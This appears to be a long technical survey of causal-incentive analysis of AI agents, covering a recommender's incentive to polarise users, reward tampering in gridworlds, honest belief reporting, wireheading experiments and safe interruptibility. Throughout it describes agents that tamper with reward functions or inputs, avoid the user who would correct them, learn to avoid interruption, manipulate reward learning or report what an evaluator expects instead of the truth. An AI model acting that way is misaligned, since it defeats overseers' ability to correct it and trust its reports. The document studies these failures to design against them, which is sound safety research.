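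That path may run through the agent's own decision. Better firmware in the fitness tracker makes the step count more accurate, which leads to better recommendations and a fitter user. The firmware therefore has value of control, even though it affects fitness only through the agent's decision. A more accurate distance estimate has no value of control, because the minimal reduction has no link from it to the recommendation. The wizard must also be able to change how the step count depends on activity. If he could only fix the count at, say, 8,000 steps a day, it would no longer carry information about the user's activity, and his help would be worthless.

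Knowing a variable can be useful when controlling it is not, and vice versa. Physical activity dirties the user's gym clothes, so the system can infer something about activity from the clothes, but dirtying them would not make the user fitter. The opposite holds for the tracker's designer. If the system already knows the firmware, it learns nothing more from knowing who wrote it, but a more skilled designer would have written better firmware.

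### Instrumental control incentives

A wizard can change things that the agent has no way of changing. To find out what the agent might use its own decision for, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, introduced what *Agent Incentives* later called the instrumental control incentive. The agent has one on X if, for every optimal policy, there is a situation the agent might find itself in and an alternative decision d such that

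E[U_{X_d}] ≠ E[U]

Both sides are averages for that situation under the optimal policy. X_d is the value X would have had if the agent had chosen d. On the left, X takes this value, while the agent's actual decision keeps all its other effects. In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt and colleagues describe this as giving the agent two copies of its decision, one that influences the world only through X and another that influences it in every other way. If changing the first copy changes the agent's utility, there is an instrumental control incentive on X.

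In the numerical example, the only optimal policy is to show the polarising post, which gets a click with probability 0.7. Let d be the neutral post. The system still shows the polarising post, but the user's opinion is moderate, as it would have been after the neutral post. The click probability is then 0.4 instead of 0.7, so there is an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinion.

Switching from the neutral to the polarising post raises the click probability by 0.2, from 0.5 to 0.7. If the user's opinion stayed moderate, the switch would lower the probability by 0.1, to 0.4. The polarising post gets more clicks only because it also polarises the user, which adds 0.3.

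A diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision D through X to a utility node. The path is necessary because the two averages are always the same without it. If no directed path leads from D to X, the agent's choice does not affect X, so X_d always equals X. If no directed path leads from X to any utility node, changing X does not change any utility.

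Carey and colleagues show that a path is enough to make the incentive possible by constructing a model in which every variable along the path copies the one before it and every other variable is 0. The agent chooses 0 or 1, and its choice passes down the path to the utility, so the only optimal choice is 1, which gives a utility of 1. Replacing X with the value it would have had if the agent had chosen 0 sends a 0 down the rest of the path, and the utility falls to 0.

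The full diagram in *Agent Incentives* also includes the user's original opinions and the system's model of those opinions, which the system consults when it picks posts. Applying all four tests to it gives:

| Variable | Value of information | Response incentive | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User's original opinions | Possible | Possible | Possible | Ruled out |
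| System's model of those opinions | Possible | Possible | Possible | Ruled out |
| User's opinions after the posts | Not defined | Ruled out | Possible | Possible |
| Clicks | Not defined | Ruled out | Possible | Possible |

The system would like users who had always been easy to please, but it can't change who they were before it showed them anything.

According to the graphical tests, wherever an instrumental control incentive is possible, positive value of control is possible too. In a particular model, however, a variable can have the incentive without the value. With the numbers above, opinion has an instrumental control incentive but no value of control. The system already achieves 0.7, the most that any combination of post and opinion can get, so it would gain nothing by setting opinion directly.

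The "≠" in the definition means that the decision's effect on X can either raise or lower the agent's utility. Suppose a user who stayed moderate would instead click on the polarising post with probability 0.8. That post would still be the best choice, since it gets 0.7 against 0.5 for the neutral one, and there would still be an instrumental control incentive on opinion, because 0.8 ≠ 0.7. But polarising the user would now lower the probability of a click, and the system would choose the post for other reasons. An instrumental control incentive therefore means that the decision's effect on X changes the agent's utility, but not always that the agent chose its action in order to have that effect. Everitt and colleagues mention a related concept of intention, by Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, that includes only the variables that determine what an optimal policy does, though they consider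 its definition insufficiently formal.

### Rewarding predicted clicks

An instrumental control incentive on the user's opinion requires an arrow from the posts to the opinion and a path from the opinion to the reward. Designers can do little about the effect of posts on people, but they choose the reward. Everitt and colleagues suggest cutting the path from the changed opinion to the reward by rewarding the system for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original opinions.

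In the example, the original user is moderate. The model predicts a click with probability 0.5 for the neutral post and 0.4 for the polarising one, so the optimal choice switches to the neutral post. If the user's opinion were changed to what a polarising post would have made it, the predicted probability would stay at 0.5, so the system no longer has an instrumental control incentive on opinion. It still has one on predicted clicks, so it continues to look for posts the user likes. The redesign reduces the company's real clicks from 70 to about 50 per hundred posts. Later work on path-specific objectives generalised the idea of removing chosen causal routes from an agent's objective.

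The result depends on what the click model has learned. Suppose engineers train it on old logs, in which everyone who saw polarising posts had already become polarised. It will predict 0.7 for the polarising post, and the system will go back to showing it. The path from opinion to reward is still missing, so by the definition there is no instrumental control incentive on opinion, yet the user ends up just as polarised as before. Carey and colleagues warn about this general problem with proxies. An incentive on a proxy can produce the same decisions as an incentive on the variable the designers wanted to protect.

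The suggested remedies are to train the click model on users who each saw only one post, or to have it treat posts as independent. Either works if opinions shift gradually over many posts. If a single post can change someone's mind before they decide whether to click, the training data will include the effect the designers wanted to exclude.

### How the definitions changed between 2019 and 2020

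The 2019 paper defined only two incentive concepts, an observation incentive (positive value of information) and an intervention incentive (positive value of control). Carey and colleagues, including Everitt and one of his 2019 co-authors, objected that these definitions "overstate the incentives shaping an agent's policy". Under them, every chess program has an intervention incentive on whether the other player resigns at once, including programs that can do nothing to bring this about. A pilot whose altimeter is beyond repair would have an observation incentive for altitude, though no policy could respond to it.

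The 2020 paper instead proposed control incentives and response incentives, which both require a path connecting the variable to the agent's decision. *Agent Incentives* combined the two papers in 2021. It kept the 2020 concepts, renamed "control incentive" to "instrumental control incentive", and restored the 2019 concepts' older names from decision analysis.

An example from the 2019 paper shows what the change achieved. A question-answering system earns a reward when its answer is correct. If people read its answer and act on it, the system could make its answers come true, for instance by predicting a bankruptcy that scares off a firm's investors. Stuart Armstrong proposed the counterfactual oracle to prevent this. After each question, the operators flip a biased coin. On heads, they read the answer and the reward is 0. On tails, nobody reads the answer, and the reward is 1 if it was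 correct and −1 if it was not.

On tails, the state of the world still affects the reward, so the 2019 test gives an intervention incentive on the world. But nobody reads the answer, so there is no arrow from it to the world and no instrumental control incentive. On heads, no arrow leads into the reward, so there is no instrumental control incentive either. The 2020 test therefore gives the relevant result in both cases, while the 2019 test needs the qualification that the system sometimes has an incentive it can't act on.

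Everitt and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection. They chose the word "intervention" over "control" because they thought an incentive to control should apply only to things the agent can influence. They also looked beyond the agent's known abilities because a diagram is only an approximation. For example, a player of Super Mario World found a sequence of ordinary button presses that makes the game run arbitrary code, and no designer would have drawn an arrow from button presses to the game's code. Value of control can identify the variables that would be worth influencing if an agent discovered such a link, so it remains useful for deciding what to protect. The instrumental control incentive is better for predicting what an agent will do in the environment as drawn.

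### Limits of the graphical tests

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge in *Agent Incentives* that the graph does not show how strong an incentive is. A SCIM with its numbers filled in gives the size of the effect, which is 0.3 for opinion in the example, but by definition an instrumental control incentive depends only on whether the effect is zero.

The analyst must also know the causal structure, which records of an agent's behaviour may not reveal. In the example, every neutral post goes with a moderate user and a click rate of 0.5, while every polarising post goes with a polarised user and a click rate of 0.7. A log of posts, opinions and clicks shows only these two patterns, so it fits equally well with a diagram that has no arrow from opinion to clicks, in which polarising posts get more clicks whatever the user's opinion. That diagram rules out an instrumental control incentive on opinion.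 To choose between the two diagrams, someone has to vary the opinion separately from the post. An appendix to *Agent Incentives* presents a similar pair of diagrams, which give the same probabilities under every policy but imply different incentives.

The 2019 paper adds two limits that concern the agent itself. An agent acts on its beliefs, which may differ from the true diagram. A recommender that has never learned the connection between opinions and clicks has no reason to exploit it deliberately. The analysis also assumes that the agent reasons causally, treating its decision as affecting only what comes after it, and not all agents reason this way.

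### More than one decision

Even when restricted to a single decision, a diagram can model a system that makes predictions, or one that picks a single option and collects a reward. It can also model an agent that acts many times, if the analyst treats the choice of its whole policy as one decision. But then, as Everitt and colleagues note in *Incentives from a causal perspective*, the analyst can no longer tell which of the agent's actions an incentive belongs to. This approach also fails when there are several agents.

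The alternative is to analyse one decision and assume that all the others follow fixed policies. This can give the wrong answer, because the other policies may adapt. In a common reinforcement learning design, one component, the actor, chooses actions to get high scores from another, the critic, whose objective is to predict the real reward. With the critic's scores held fixed, no path runs from the action through the state of the world to the actor's score, so the single-decision test rules out an instrumental control incentive on the state. In practice, the critic learns to give high scores to actions that lead to reward, so the actor behaves as if it were trying to control the state.

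The 2019 paper promised a second part on several decisions and several agents. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) solved part of this problem, covering one of the four concepts, value of information, for a single agent making several decisions. A diagram is soluble if its decisions can be ordered so that the agent can work out the best rule for each one without knowing which rules it followed at the earlier ones. This always holds for an agent that remembers everything it has seen and done, and it holds for some agents that forget.

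In their test, the analyst removes nonrequisite information links one at a time, rechecking the remaining links after each removal because removing one link can make another nonrequisite. The process ends when no nonrequisite links remain, and the order of removal does not affect the final diagram. Nilsson and Lauritzen had proved in 2000 that the deleted links never carry valuable information. Van Merwijk and colleagues proved the converse for observations of the environment, that every surviving link is valuable in at least one model.

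The proof for single decisions fails here because a later decision can substitute for an earlier one. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for reporting a random bit X, and it can observe X before either of two decisions. It can report X at the later decision, so observing X before the earlier one adds no value.

Van Merwijk and colleagues solve this by giving the later decision a task of its own. Two further random bits are in positions 0 and 1, and the earlier decision determines which of them the agent will see. At the later decision, the agent names a position and the value of the bit there. It earns 1 if the value is right and another 1 if the position equals X. An agent that sees X at the earlier decision reveals the bit in position X, reports it, and earns 2. If it doesn't see X by then, it may reveal the wrong bit. It must then either name the wrong position or guess the value, so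 it can't be sure of earning 2. Most of the proof shows that tasks like this can be nested for any number of decisions without interfering with each other.

They applied the test to a robot that receives orders from a person at every step and doesn't know the reward. The links from the orders remain, so the orders can have value of information. This supports an earlier informal claim that such a robot can learn about the reward from its orders. They also added the test to PyCID, an open-source Python library for building and analysing causal influence diagrams. PyCID's previous version of the test worked only for single decisions.

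The result does not cover the value of remembering one's own past decisions. If an agent makes two decisions that jointly determine its utility, the test does not remove the link from the earlier decision to the later one, even though the agent can choose the best pair in advance and then has no need to remember the first. Van Merwijk and colleagues also left response incentives, value of control and instrumental control incentives to future work. Their paper therefore provides no test for whether an agent that acts many times could gain at a particular step by changing a user's opinion.

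## Reward tampering recast as causal diagrams, 2019 to 2021

Tampering usually takes more than one step, because the agent changes something now and collects the extra reward later. The graphical tests for single decisions don't directly cover this, so Everitt and colleagues examined the paths for each agent design one by one in their paper on reward tampering, first released in 2019 and revised in 2021. They used the path test for instrumental control incentives and one further rule: if every path from a variable to a reward passes through another of the agent's own actions, the agent can gain from influencing the variable only by making it more informative.

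They applied both to two kinds of tampering. In reward function tampering, the agent changes the function that computes its reward or the feedback that updates that function. In reward-input tampering, the agent changes the information the function receives. For each kind, they looked for designs under which an agent gains nothing by tampering, however capable it becomes. Designers could also isolate or encrypt the reward process, but Everitt and colleagues did not expect such defences to hold indefinitely against more capable agents.

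### A reward function within reach

To study the first kind of tampering, they put the reward function inside the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld. Two tiles on the floor hold the numbers Θ_diamond and Θ_rock, and the agent's reward at step t is

R_t = Θ_diamond,t · (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock,t · (rocks in the goal area)

Each number flips between −1 and +1 when the agent steps on its tile. A third tile holds the user, and when the agent visits it, the numbers change to the values the user intends, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. Initially the numbers are reversed, so the implemented reward function rewards rocks and penalises diamonds.

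The grid contains one diamond and two rocks. If all three fit in the goal area, the agent can end up with these rewards at each step:

| What the agent does | Reward it receives | Reward under the intended function |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Avoids the user and gathers the rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Visits the user and gathers the diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Sets both numbers to +1 and gathers everything | 3 | −1 |

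Given enough time, an optimal standard agent sets both numbers to +1 and gathers everything. The path A1 → Θ2 → R2 in the diagram makes this possible, because the first action can change the reward function at step 2, which affects the reward at that step. The designers want the agent to earn its reward only along A1 → S2 → R2, by changing the state of the grid.

Nothing in the grid marks the number tiles as a reward function, and someone else could describe the same grid as a puzzle with two switches. Everitt and colleagues therefore define tampering relative to conditions that the designers take for granted. Here, the designers assume that the agent doesn't walk around the user and doesn't step on the number tiles. An agent tampers if it influences the reward function by breaking one of these conditions. Dodging the user therefore counts as tampering, even though the agent never touches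 the number tiles.

The blog post *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* presents a version of the same problem based on the puzzle game "Baba Is You", in which the player can push around the words in the grid that set the rules. Rocks outnumber diamonds, so the highest-scoring strategy starts with pushing the reward-word.

### Judging the future by today's reward function

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine evaluates each possible rewrite of its own code with its current utility function. Everitt and colleagues apply the same idea to reinforcement learning and call it current-reward-function optimisation. At step k, the agent scores every future state with its current reward function, so it maximises the sum of R(S_t; Θ_k) over future steps t, whereas a standard agent maximises the sum of R(S_t; Θ_t). In the causal diagram, this removes the arrow from later reward functions to the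 rewards the agent is planning for.

A second route remains, because the later reward function determines the agent's later actions. To show this, Everitt and colleagues draw the agent at each step as a separate player with its own rewards. The path for the first player is A1 → Θ2 → A2 → S3 → R3, where R3 is the first player's score for the third state.

A change-considering agent takes this path into account. It corresponds to the "realistic" agent of the 2016 work on self-modification. Its pseudo-code works backwards from the last step. At each step, it computes what the agent would do for every possible state and reward function, then uses these predictions to choose the action at the step before.

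In the gridworld, the agent starts with a reward function under which gathering rocks is worth 2 per step. If it visits the user, its later self will gather the diamond, which is worth −1 under the current function. If it flips the diamond number, its later self will gather everything, which is worth 2 − 1 = 1. The optimal choice is to walk around the user, leave the numbers alone and gather rocks, so the agent protects its reward function even though that function is wrong.

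A change-ignoring agent plans as if its present reward function will also determine all its later actions. This assumption removes the arrow from Θ2 to A2 in the agent's planning, and with it the last path from Θ2 to the agent's rewards. The agent's algorithm is simpler because it doesn't have to predict changes to the reward function.

This agent also begins by planning to gather rocks. It starts next to a wall with the user directly below, so the shortest route to the rocks crosses the user's tile. Crossing that tile corrects the reward function, and the agent then uses the corrected function to make a new plan and gathers the diamond as intended.

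The good outcome depends partly on the layout. A change-ignoring agent has no reason to visit or avoid the user. If the user stood in a far corner, the agent would gather rocks and never receive the correction. If a number tile lay on its shortest route, it would step on the tile. Everitt and colleagues claim only that the agent has no instrumental goal to influence the reward function, so it could still do so by accident.

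They think the choice between the two designs depends on whether it is more important to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. They also suggest that Q-learning may be naturally change-ignoring and some variants of Sarsa change-considering.

### Three missing arrows

The 2016 theorems on self-modification relied on an assumption called modification independence. Everitt and colleagues found that it combined three assumptions, each corresponding to arrows missing from the diagram.

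The first assumption is that the reward function is private, so no arrow runs from it to later states of the world. The Simpleton Gambit breaks this assumption because the environment rewards the agent for changing itself. A more ordinary example is a negotiation between two companies' agents that can read each other's code. If one agent cooperates only with partners whose reward function rewards fair deals, the other can gain by rewriting its own reward function to do the same.

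The reward function must also be uninformative, meaning that the agent can't use what the user wants to predict what will happen next in the world. In practice, it often can. For example, if managers update a warehouse agent's targets shortly before new goods arrive, the agent can infer from the new targets which goods are coming. A change-considering agent could therefore gain by provoking an early update. The assumption is unnecessary for a change-ignoring agent, because such an agent plans as if it will never see later reward functions.

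Finally, rewards must be state-based, meaning that they may depend on the state of the world but not on which reward function is in place at the time. A company could easily break this assumption by subtracting points whenever its staff have to correct the agent. Each correction then lowers the agent's reward under its present function, so even a change-ignoring agent has a reason to avoid the staff who correct it.

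Everitt and colleagues accept that many real settings won't fully satisfy the three assumptions. They argue that writing the assumptions down lets designers judge, case by case, how badly each one fails and with what consequences. Designers could not easily have done this with the single assumption from 2016.

### Learning what the user wants

A change-ignoring agent doesn't resist correction, but it doesn't plan for it either. In the gridworld, the agent can push objects but not pull them. If the diamond blocked its way to the rocks, it might push the diamond into a corner and be unable to retrieve it when the user later asked for diamonds. An agent that tries to learn what the user wants could keep the diamond within reach.

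Everitt and colleagues describe two such designs. In direct learning, the rewards depend on the intended reward function, which the agent cannot change, and whatever the user says or does is evidence about that function. The only directed paths from this evidence to the rewards pass through the agent's later actions, so the agent can gain from influencing the evidence only by making it more informative. In the gridworld, the agent goes straight to the user and then gathers the diamond.

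The weak point is the agent's model of how the user's messages relate to the user's wishes. The agent never observes the intended reward, so it cannot learn this model from experience and the designers have to supply it. Suppose the agent initially considers it equally likely that the user wants rocks or diamonds, and under its model the user names the right object 90% of the time. If the agent accidentally corrupts a message to read "rocks", its probability for rocks rises from 0.5 to 0.9. A model that accounted for the corruption would leave it at 0.5. A common proposal is to model users as roughly rational in pursuing their goals, but a corrupted message may not resemble anything a rational user would send.

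In the other design, the agent optimises a counterfactual reward function, the one it would have had if it had followed a fixed, safe policy. The diagram contains two copies of the world, one for what actually happens and one for what would have happened under the safe policy. The rewards depend on the actual states and on the reward function from the second copy, which the agent's actual actions cannot affect. If the safe policy is to go to the user and stay there, an agent that has learned how the user behaves can predict that the function would have ended up rewarding diamonds, so it gathers the diamond.

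This design needs no hand-written model of the user's messages, but the agent must accurately predict what the user would have done. It may also ignore a real update if the user would not have made it under the safe policy. Both designs leave the agent with a reason to gather information, and Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates its user. They suggest making the agent change-ignoring with respect to the learning process, so that the user can switch off the learning if it causes problems.

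### Rigged learning in a small experiment

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) worked out when an agent can manipulate the process by which it learns its reward function. They call the process uninfluenceable if its result depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but not change. They call it unriggable if the agent's choice of policy doesn't affect the expected result.

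Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an agent can still manipulate an unriggable one. In one example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent earns 1 if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to be rewarded for the other side's win instead. Either way, the probability that it will be rewarded for a white win is one half, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is easier than winning, so the agent chooses to be rewarded for the other side's win.

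Everitt and colleagues describe a process as uninfluenceable if its expected output is the same whatever the agent does. Under Armstrong's definitions, this is the weaker condition, which the chess agent meets. The imprecision doesn't affect their two designs, since Armstrong and colleagues confirm that the designs in the 2019 version were uninfluenceable in the stronger sense.

Armstrong and colleagues also ran experiments in which the agent is a child choosing between careers on a four-by-three grid. Entering the square with the money gives a reward of 10 if the right career is banking, and entering the square with the stethoscope gives a reward of 1 if the right career is medicine. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1. The father is one square from the child and the mother is two squares away.

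The standard agent adopts whichever career the first parent it asks recommends, and until it asks, it counts each career as half right. The counterfactual agent adopts the career the mother would recommend if asked. The experimenters trained both with Q-learning, running each set-up 1,000 times, and used the mother's recommendation as the correct answer. The learned policies and their expected rewards by that measure were:

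| What the parents would recommend | Standard agent | Reward | Counterfactual agent | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mother banking, father medicine | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | Takes the money at once | 9.9 |
| Both medicine | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope at once | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to recommend either, independently | Asks the father and follows his advice | 2.45 | Asks the mother and follows her advice | 5.0 |
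| Both the same, equally likely to be either | Asks the father and follows his advice | 5.2 | Asks the father and follows his advice | 5.2 |

When both parents would recommend medicine, the standard agent has in effect learned that asking leads to the less rewarding career, so it doesn't ask. It estimates its own reward as half of 10 minus the penalty for a step, or 4.9. In the first row, it walks to the mother for an answer that is already certain, although going straight to the money would be better under either reward function.

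These experiments tested the theory directly, and an ordinary learning algorithm found the manipulations that the theory predicts. The comparison favours the counterfactual agent, though, because the experimenters scored both agents by the objective that only the counterfactual agent was built to pursue. In the first two set-ups, the mother's answer was fixed in advance, so the counterfactual agent could act on it without asking. In the other two, it could find out by asking a parent. A deployed system would often have to estimate what its users would have said. Armstrong and colleagues add that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while it runs.

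### Tampering with what the reward function sees

None of these designs helps if the reward function is correct but receives false information. In the second version of the gridworld, the agent sees only four tiles above and to the right of itself, and the reward function receives the same view. The reward is the number of diamonds in the latest view of the goal area. Two special tiles add fake diamonds or fake rocks to the view, and these stay there wherever the agent goes, like pictures taped to a camera lens. Trying to add a fifth fake removes them all.

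An optimal standard agent covers its whole view with fake diamonds and walks to the goal area without delivering anything. The causal path is A1 → Θ2^O → O2 → R2, where Θ^O is the relationship between the grid and the view. Taping over the lens hinders the agent, which needs the same camera to find its way. If the designers gave the reward function its own camera, this drawback would disappear and the incentive to tamper would grow.

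One solution is a history-based reward function, which depends on everything the agent has seen and done. Such a function can check whether the agent has followed a particular policy. In the gridworld, it could give reward only if the agent moves up, moves right and then stops, which is the best way to deliver the diamond. A suitable function exists whenever some deterministic policy reliably does the task, but a designer who already knew that policy could program it directly. History-based rewards leave the tampering path in place, but the agent gains nothing by using it. They can't prevent reward function tampering, because a reward function can't penalise the agent once it has been replaced.

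The more practical proposal develops Hibbard's idea of defining utility over the agent's model of the world. An agent that plans ahead maintains a belief state, a summary of what it has learned from its past actions and observations. A belief-based reward function takes this belief state as input. If the agent tapes a fake diamond to its lens, an accurate belief state still records where the real diamond is, so the reward doesn't change.

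The agent's predictive model, which produces the belief state, now becomes a possible target. Suppose the model represents 90% confidence that the diamond is in the goal area as (0.9, 0.1), and a retrained model represents the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the first model would reward the opposite behaviour. A change-considering agent therefore has a reason to protect its model from retraining. The path A1 → Θ2^PM → A2 → B3 → R3 represents this incentive, where Θ^PM is the predictive model and B is the belief state. A change-ignoring agent plans as if the present model will remain in use, which removes the path.

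This works only if the reward function interprets the belief state correctly and the observations sometimes reveal how the task is going. A model trained to predict future observations need not track a diamond that will never appear in them again. In the gridworld, the agent can clear its lens, so the diamond's real position still affects its later observations.

The table shows how an optimal agent of each design behaves. The first five rows refer to the grid with the number tiles and the last two to the grid with fake diamonds.

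| Agent design | Path removed | Assumptions | Predicted behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | None | None | Sets both numbers to +1 and gathers rocks and diamonds |
| Change-considering | Later reward functions to rewards, except through later actions | Private, uninformative, state-based | Avoids the user and gathers rocks |
| Change-ignoring | Later reward functions to rewards, including through later actions | Private, state-based | Does not avoid the user, and gathers diamonds |
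| Direct learning | User's messages to rewards, except through later actions | Versions of all three for the user's messages, plus a good model of the user | Visits the user at once, then gathers diamonds |
| Counterfactual reward function | Actual reward functions to rewards, except through later actions | All three, plus accurate predictions of what the user would have done | Gathers diamonds |
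| History-based rewards | None | A deterministic policy that reliably does the task | Follows the one route that pays |
| Belief-based rewards, change-ignoring | Later predictive models to rewards | Private model, fixed reward function, readable beliefs, informative observations | Delivers the real diamond, given a suitable reward function |

Designers can combine several of these, for instance by giving a change-ignoring agent belief-based rewards, but they must still work out what to reward by other means.

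### Reading the belief state

Everitt and colleagues argued that because a change-ignoring agent leaves its predictive model alone, its belief states keep a stable relationship to the world and are interpretable "at least in principle". *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026), which Everitt co-wrote, explains why designers may find it hard to interpret these beliefs in practice. It studies how to train an AI system to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about things its developers cannot observe.

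In the diagram, an agent gives an answer D to a question about a variable Y. An evaluator E makes its best guess about Y, and the agent gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches that guess and 0 otherwise. An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the value the agent considers most probable. An agent that instead reports what the evaluator will guess is an "evaluation simulator".

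Their first theorem covers evaluators that make predictable mistakes during training. When the agent can tell that the evaluator's guess on some questions will probably be wrong, the wrong answer to those questions earns more reward, so every optimal agent gives it.

The second theorem, the impossibility result, applies when the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other situations. In the paper's example, an engineer correctly labels a set of code samples as working or broken, and the agent learns to predict the labels. After training, it gets code with a bug that the engineer would have missed. An agent that perfectly reports whether code works gives the same answers on every training sample as an evaluation simulator, which perfectly reports what the engineer would say. If the training method does not favor any one of the agents that perform optimally in training,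 it may produce the evaluation simulator.

The theorem establishes a possibility without estimating its likelihood. It rests mostly on the assumption of indifference, so it might not apply to a training method that examined the agent's internal workings or happened to favour honest agents. Both theorems also assume that the developers and the agent divide the world into the same variables, that the agent makes no mistakes about its own observations, and that each question is about the value of one variable. The first theorem further requires a single decision that affects only the score, and an environment in which the best policy depends on the circumstances.

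Friedl and colleagues do not discuss belief-based rewards, but their argument seems to apply to them. A belief-based reward function needs a translator that takes in the belief state and outputs whether the diamond is in the goal area. Suppose designers train the translator on a thousand situations labelled by looking through a clean camera. One possible translator outputs whether the agent believes the diamond is there, and another outputs whether a person looking through the camera would believe it. The belief state contains what the second translator needs, because the agent's model has to predict what the camera will show. Both translators match all thousand labels, but the second gives reward when the agent tapes a fake diamond to the lens.

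The designers could add correctly labelled examples with a taped lens, but this protects only against the tricks they think of. They could write the translator by hand in a gridworld, but for a large neural network, correct labels alone can't guarantee that the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs as intended. Belief-based rewards would also need a way to check the translator against the network's internal workings, or a good reason to expect training to favour the right translator.

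### Experiments with AIXIjs

Everitt and colleagues derived all the behaviours in their gridworlds for optimal agents. They give pseudo-code for the designs but no results from trained agents, and they describe developing practical algorithms and testing them empirically as an important next step. Code for the grid with the number tiles is public in DeepMind's AI Safety Gridworlds, but it isn't clear that anyone has trained agents in it. In 2020, DeepMind researchers tested a different remedy, decoupled approval, in deep reinforcement learning.

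The closest experiments from 2019 used a different gridworld. In *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019) drew on earlier causal diagrams by Everitt and Hutter to list the parts of itself that an agent might tamper with. They tested some of these cases in AIXIjs, a JavaScript program that runs an approximation of AIXI. The approximation plans by sampling possible futures because it can't calculate them all.

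In these grids, the agent normally earns reward by finding a dispenser whose location it doesn't know. *AIXIjs* (2017) describes the original demonstration, which added a tile that replaces all the agent's later rewards with the largest number the program can safely handle, about 10^16. Majha and colleagues repeated this and built three variants. In the first, the tile changes the reward function so that every state receives the maximum reward. In the second, it replaces the agent's observations with views of reward dispensers. In the third, it changes the function that produces the observations so that every location looks like a dispenser.

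The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 20 by 20 tiles. Agents with little computing power didn't always discover the opportunity to tamper, but agents allowed to plan far enough ahead tampered consistently. This agrees with the diagrams, which each contain a path from the agent's action to its reward through the tampered part. It also supports the view that a weak agent's good behaviour is little evidence of how a stronger agent with the same design would act.

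The experiments are a one-sided test of the causal analysis. A diagram's firm predictions concern missing paths. It follows from one of Majha and colleagues' own diagrams, for example, that if the reward depends on the true state of the grid and not on the agent's observations, the agent gains nothing by falsifying those observations. They could have tested this by placing the observation tile in such a grid and checking whether the agent ignored it. But all four of their experiments used designs in which tampering increases the agent's reward, and with a reward of 10^16 available, the result was easy to predict.

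Majha and colleagues also drew a diagram for an agent with belief-based rewards. They worried that a cleaning robot rewarded for believing that a room is tidy might locate that belief in its memory and edit it. They were unsure whether an agent that updates its beliefs by exact Bayesian reasoning would have any reason to do this, and they did not test the question in their experiments.

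## Interruption and off switches tested in gridworlds, 2016 to 2021

Researchers studying off switches compared algorithms predicted to learn to disable the switch with algorithms predicted not to, a comparison missing from Majha and colleagues' experiments. The predictions started from theorems about Q-learning and Sarsa.

In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong describe a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, the operator shuts the robot down outside and carries it back in, so the robot gets 0. Going out for a box therefore has an average reward of only 0.5, and the robot learns to stay indoors. The reward function is correct, but the operator's interventions have changed the task the robot learns.

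Deleting the interrupted episodes from the training data can also bias what the robot learns. If an operator usually stops it just before it falls off a ledge, it didn't fall in most of the remaining episodes near the ledge, so it learns to treat the ledge as safe.

Orseau and Armstrong instead treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's policy, so that it doesn't look like part of the task. Their interruption scheme has three parts:

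- I determines, from what has happened so far, whether an interruption should begin, for instance because the operator has sent a signal.
- π_INT is the policy that controls the agent during the interruption. It might keep a robot still.
- θ_t is the probability that the interruption takes effect at step t when I calls for one.

An algorithm is safely interruptible if, for any I and π_INT, there is a sequence θ_t rising to 1 under which the agent learns a policy that would be optimal if nobody interrupted it again. This is stronger than having a working off switch. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that designers can make any policy interruptible by overriding it, but the overrides may change what the agent learns.

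### The next action in the update

Q-learning and Sarsa both keep a table of values Q(s, a), which estimate the total future reward from taking action a in state s. When an action earns a reward r and leads to state s′, each algorithm moves Q(s, a) towards a target:

- Q-learning: r + γ · max_{a′} Q(s′, a′)
- Sarsa: r + γ · Q(s′, a_next), where a_next is the action the agent actually takes next

During an interruption, π_INT determines a_next, so interruptions lower Sarsa's estimate of the states where they happen. Q-learning uses the action with the highest estimated value in s′, even if an interruption prevents the agent from taking it. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

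Their counterexample for Sarsa has two states and a discount factor of 0.5. In the first state, action b earns 0.9 and leaves the agent where it is. Action a earns 1 and leads to the second state, where a earns another 1, but an interruption forces the agent to take b, which earns 0. Without interruptions, always choosing a is worth 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 and always choosing b is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8. If interruptions happen at least half the time in the second state, a is worth at most 1 + 0.5 · 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.75, even if every later reward is 1. Sarsa therefore learns to choose b and avoid the state where interruptions happen.

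A small change gives Sarsa the property as well. In "Safe Sarsa", the update uses an action sampled from the agent's own policy instead of the imposed one.

Orseau and Armstrong also proved a version of the result for a universal agent. AIXI doesn't explore enough to guarantee that it learns the optimal policy, so they used an agent by Lattimore and Hutter that acts on the first program in a list that fits its history and explores at random in ever longer bursts. In deterministic computable worlds, its average shortfall from uninterrupted optimal behaviour shrinks towards zero over time. They offer this as a counterexample to the claim that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown because shutdown lowers its expected reward. The result shows that resistance isn't inevitable, but the agent has this property only because its designers made it ignore interruptions when planning.

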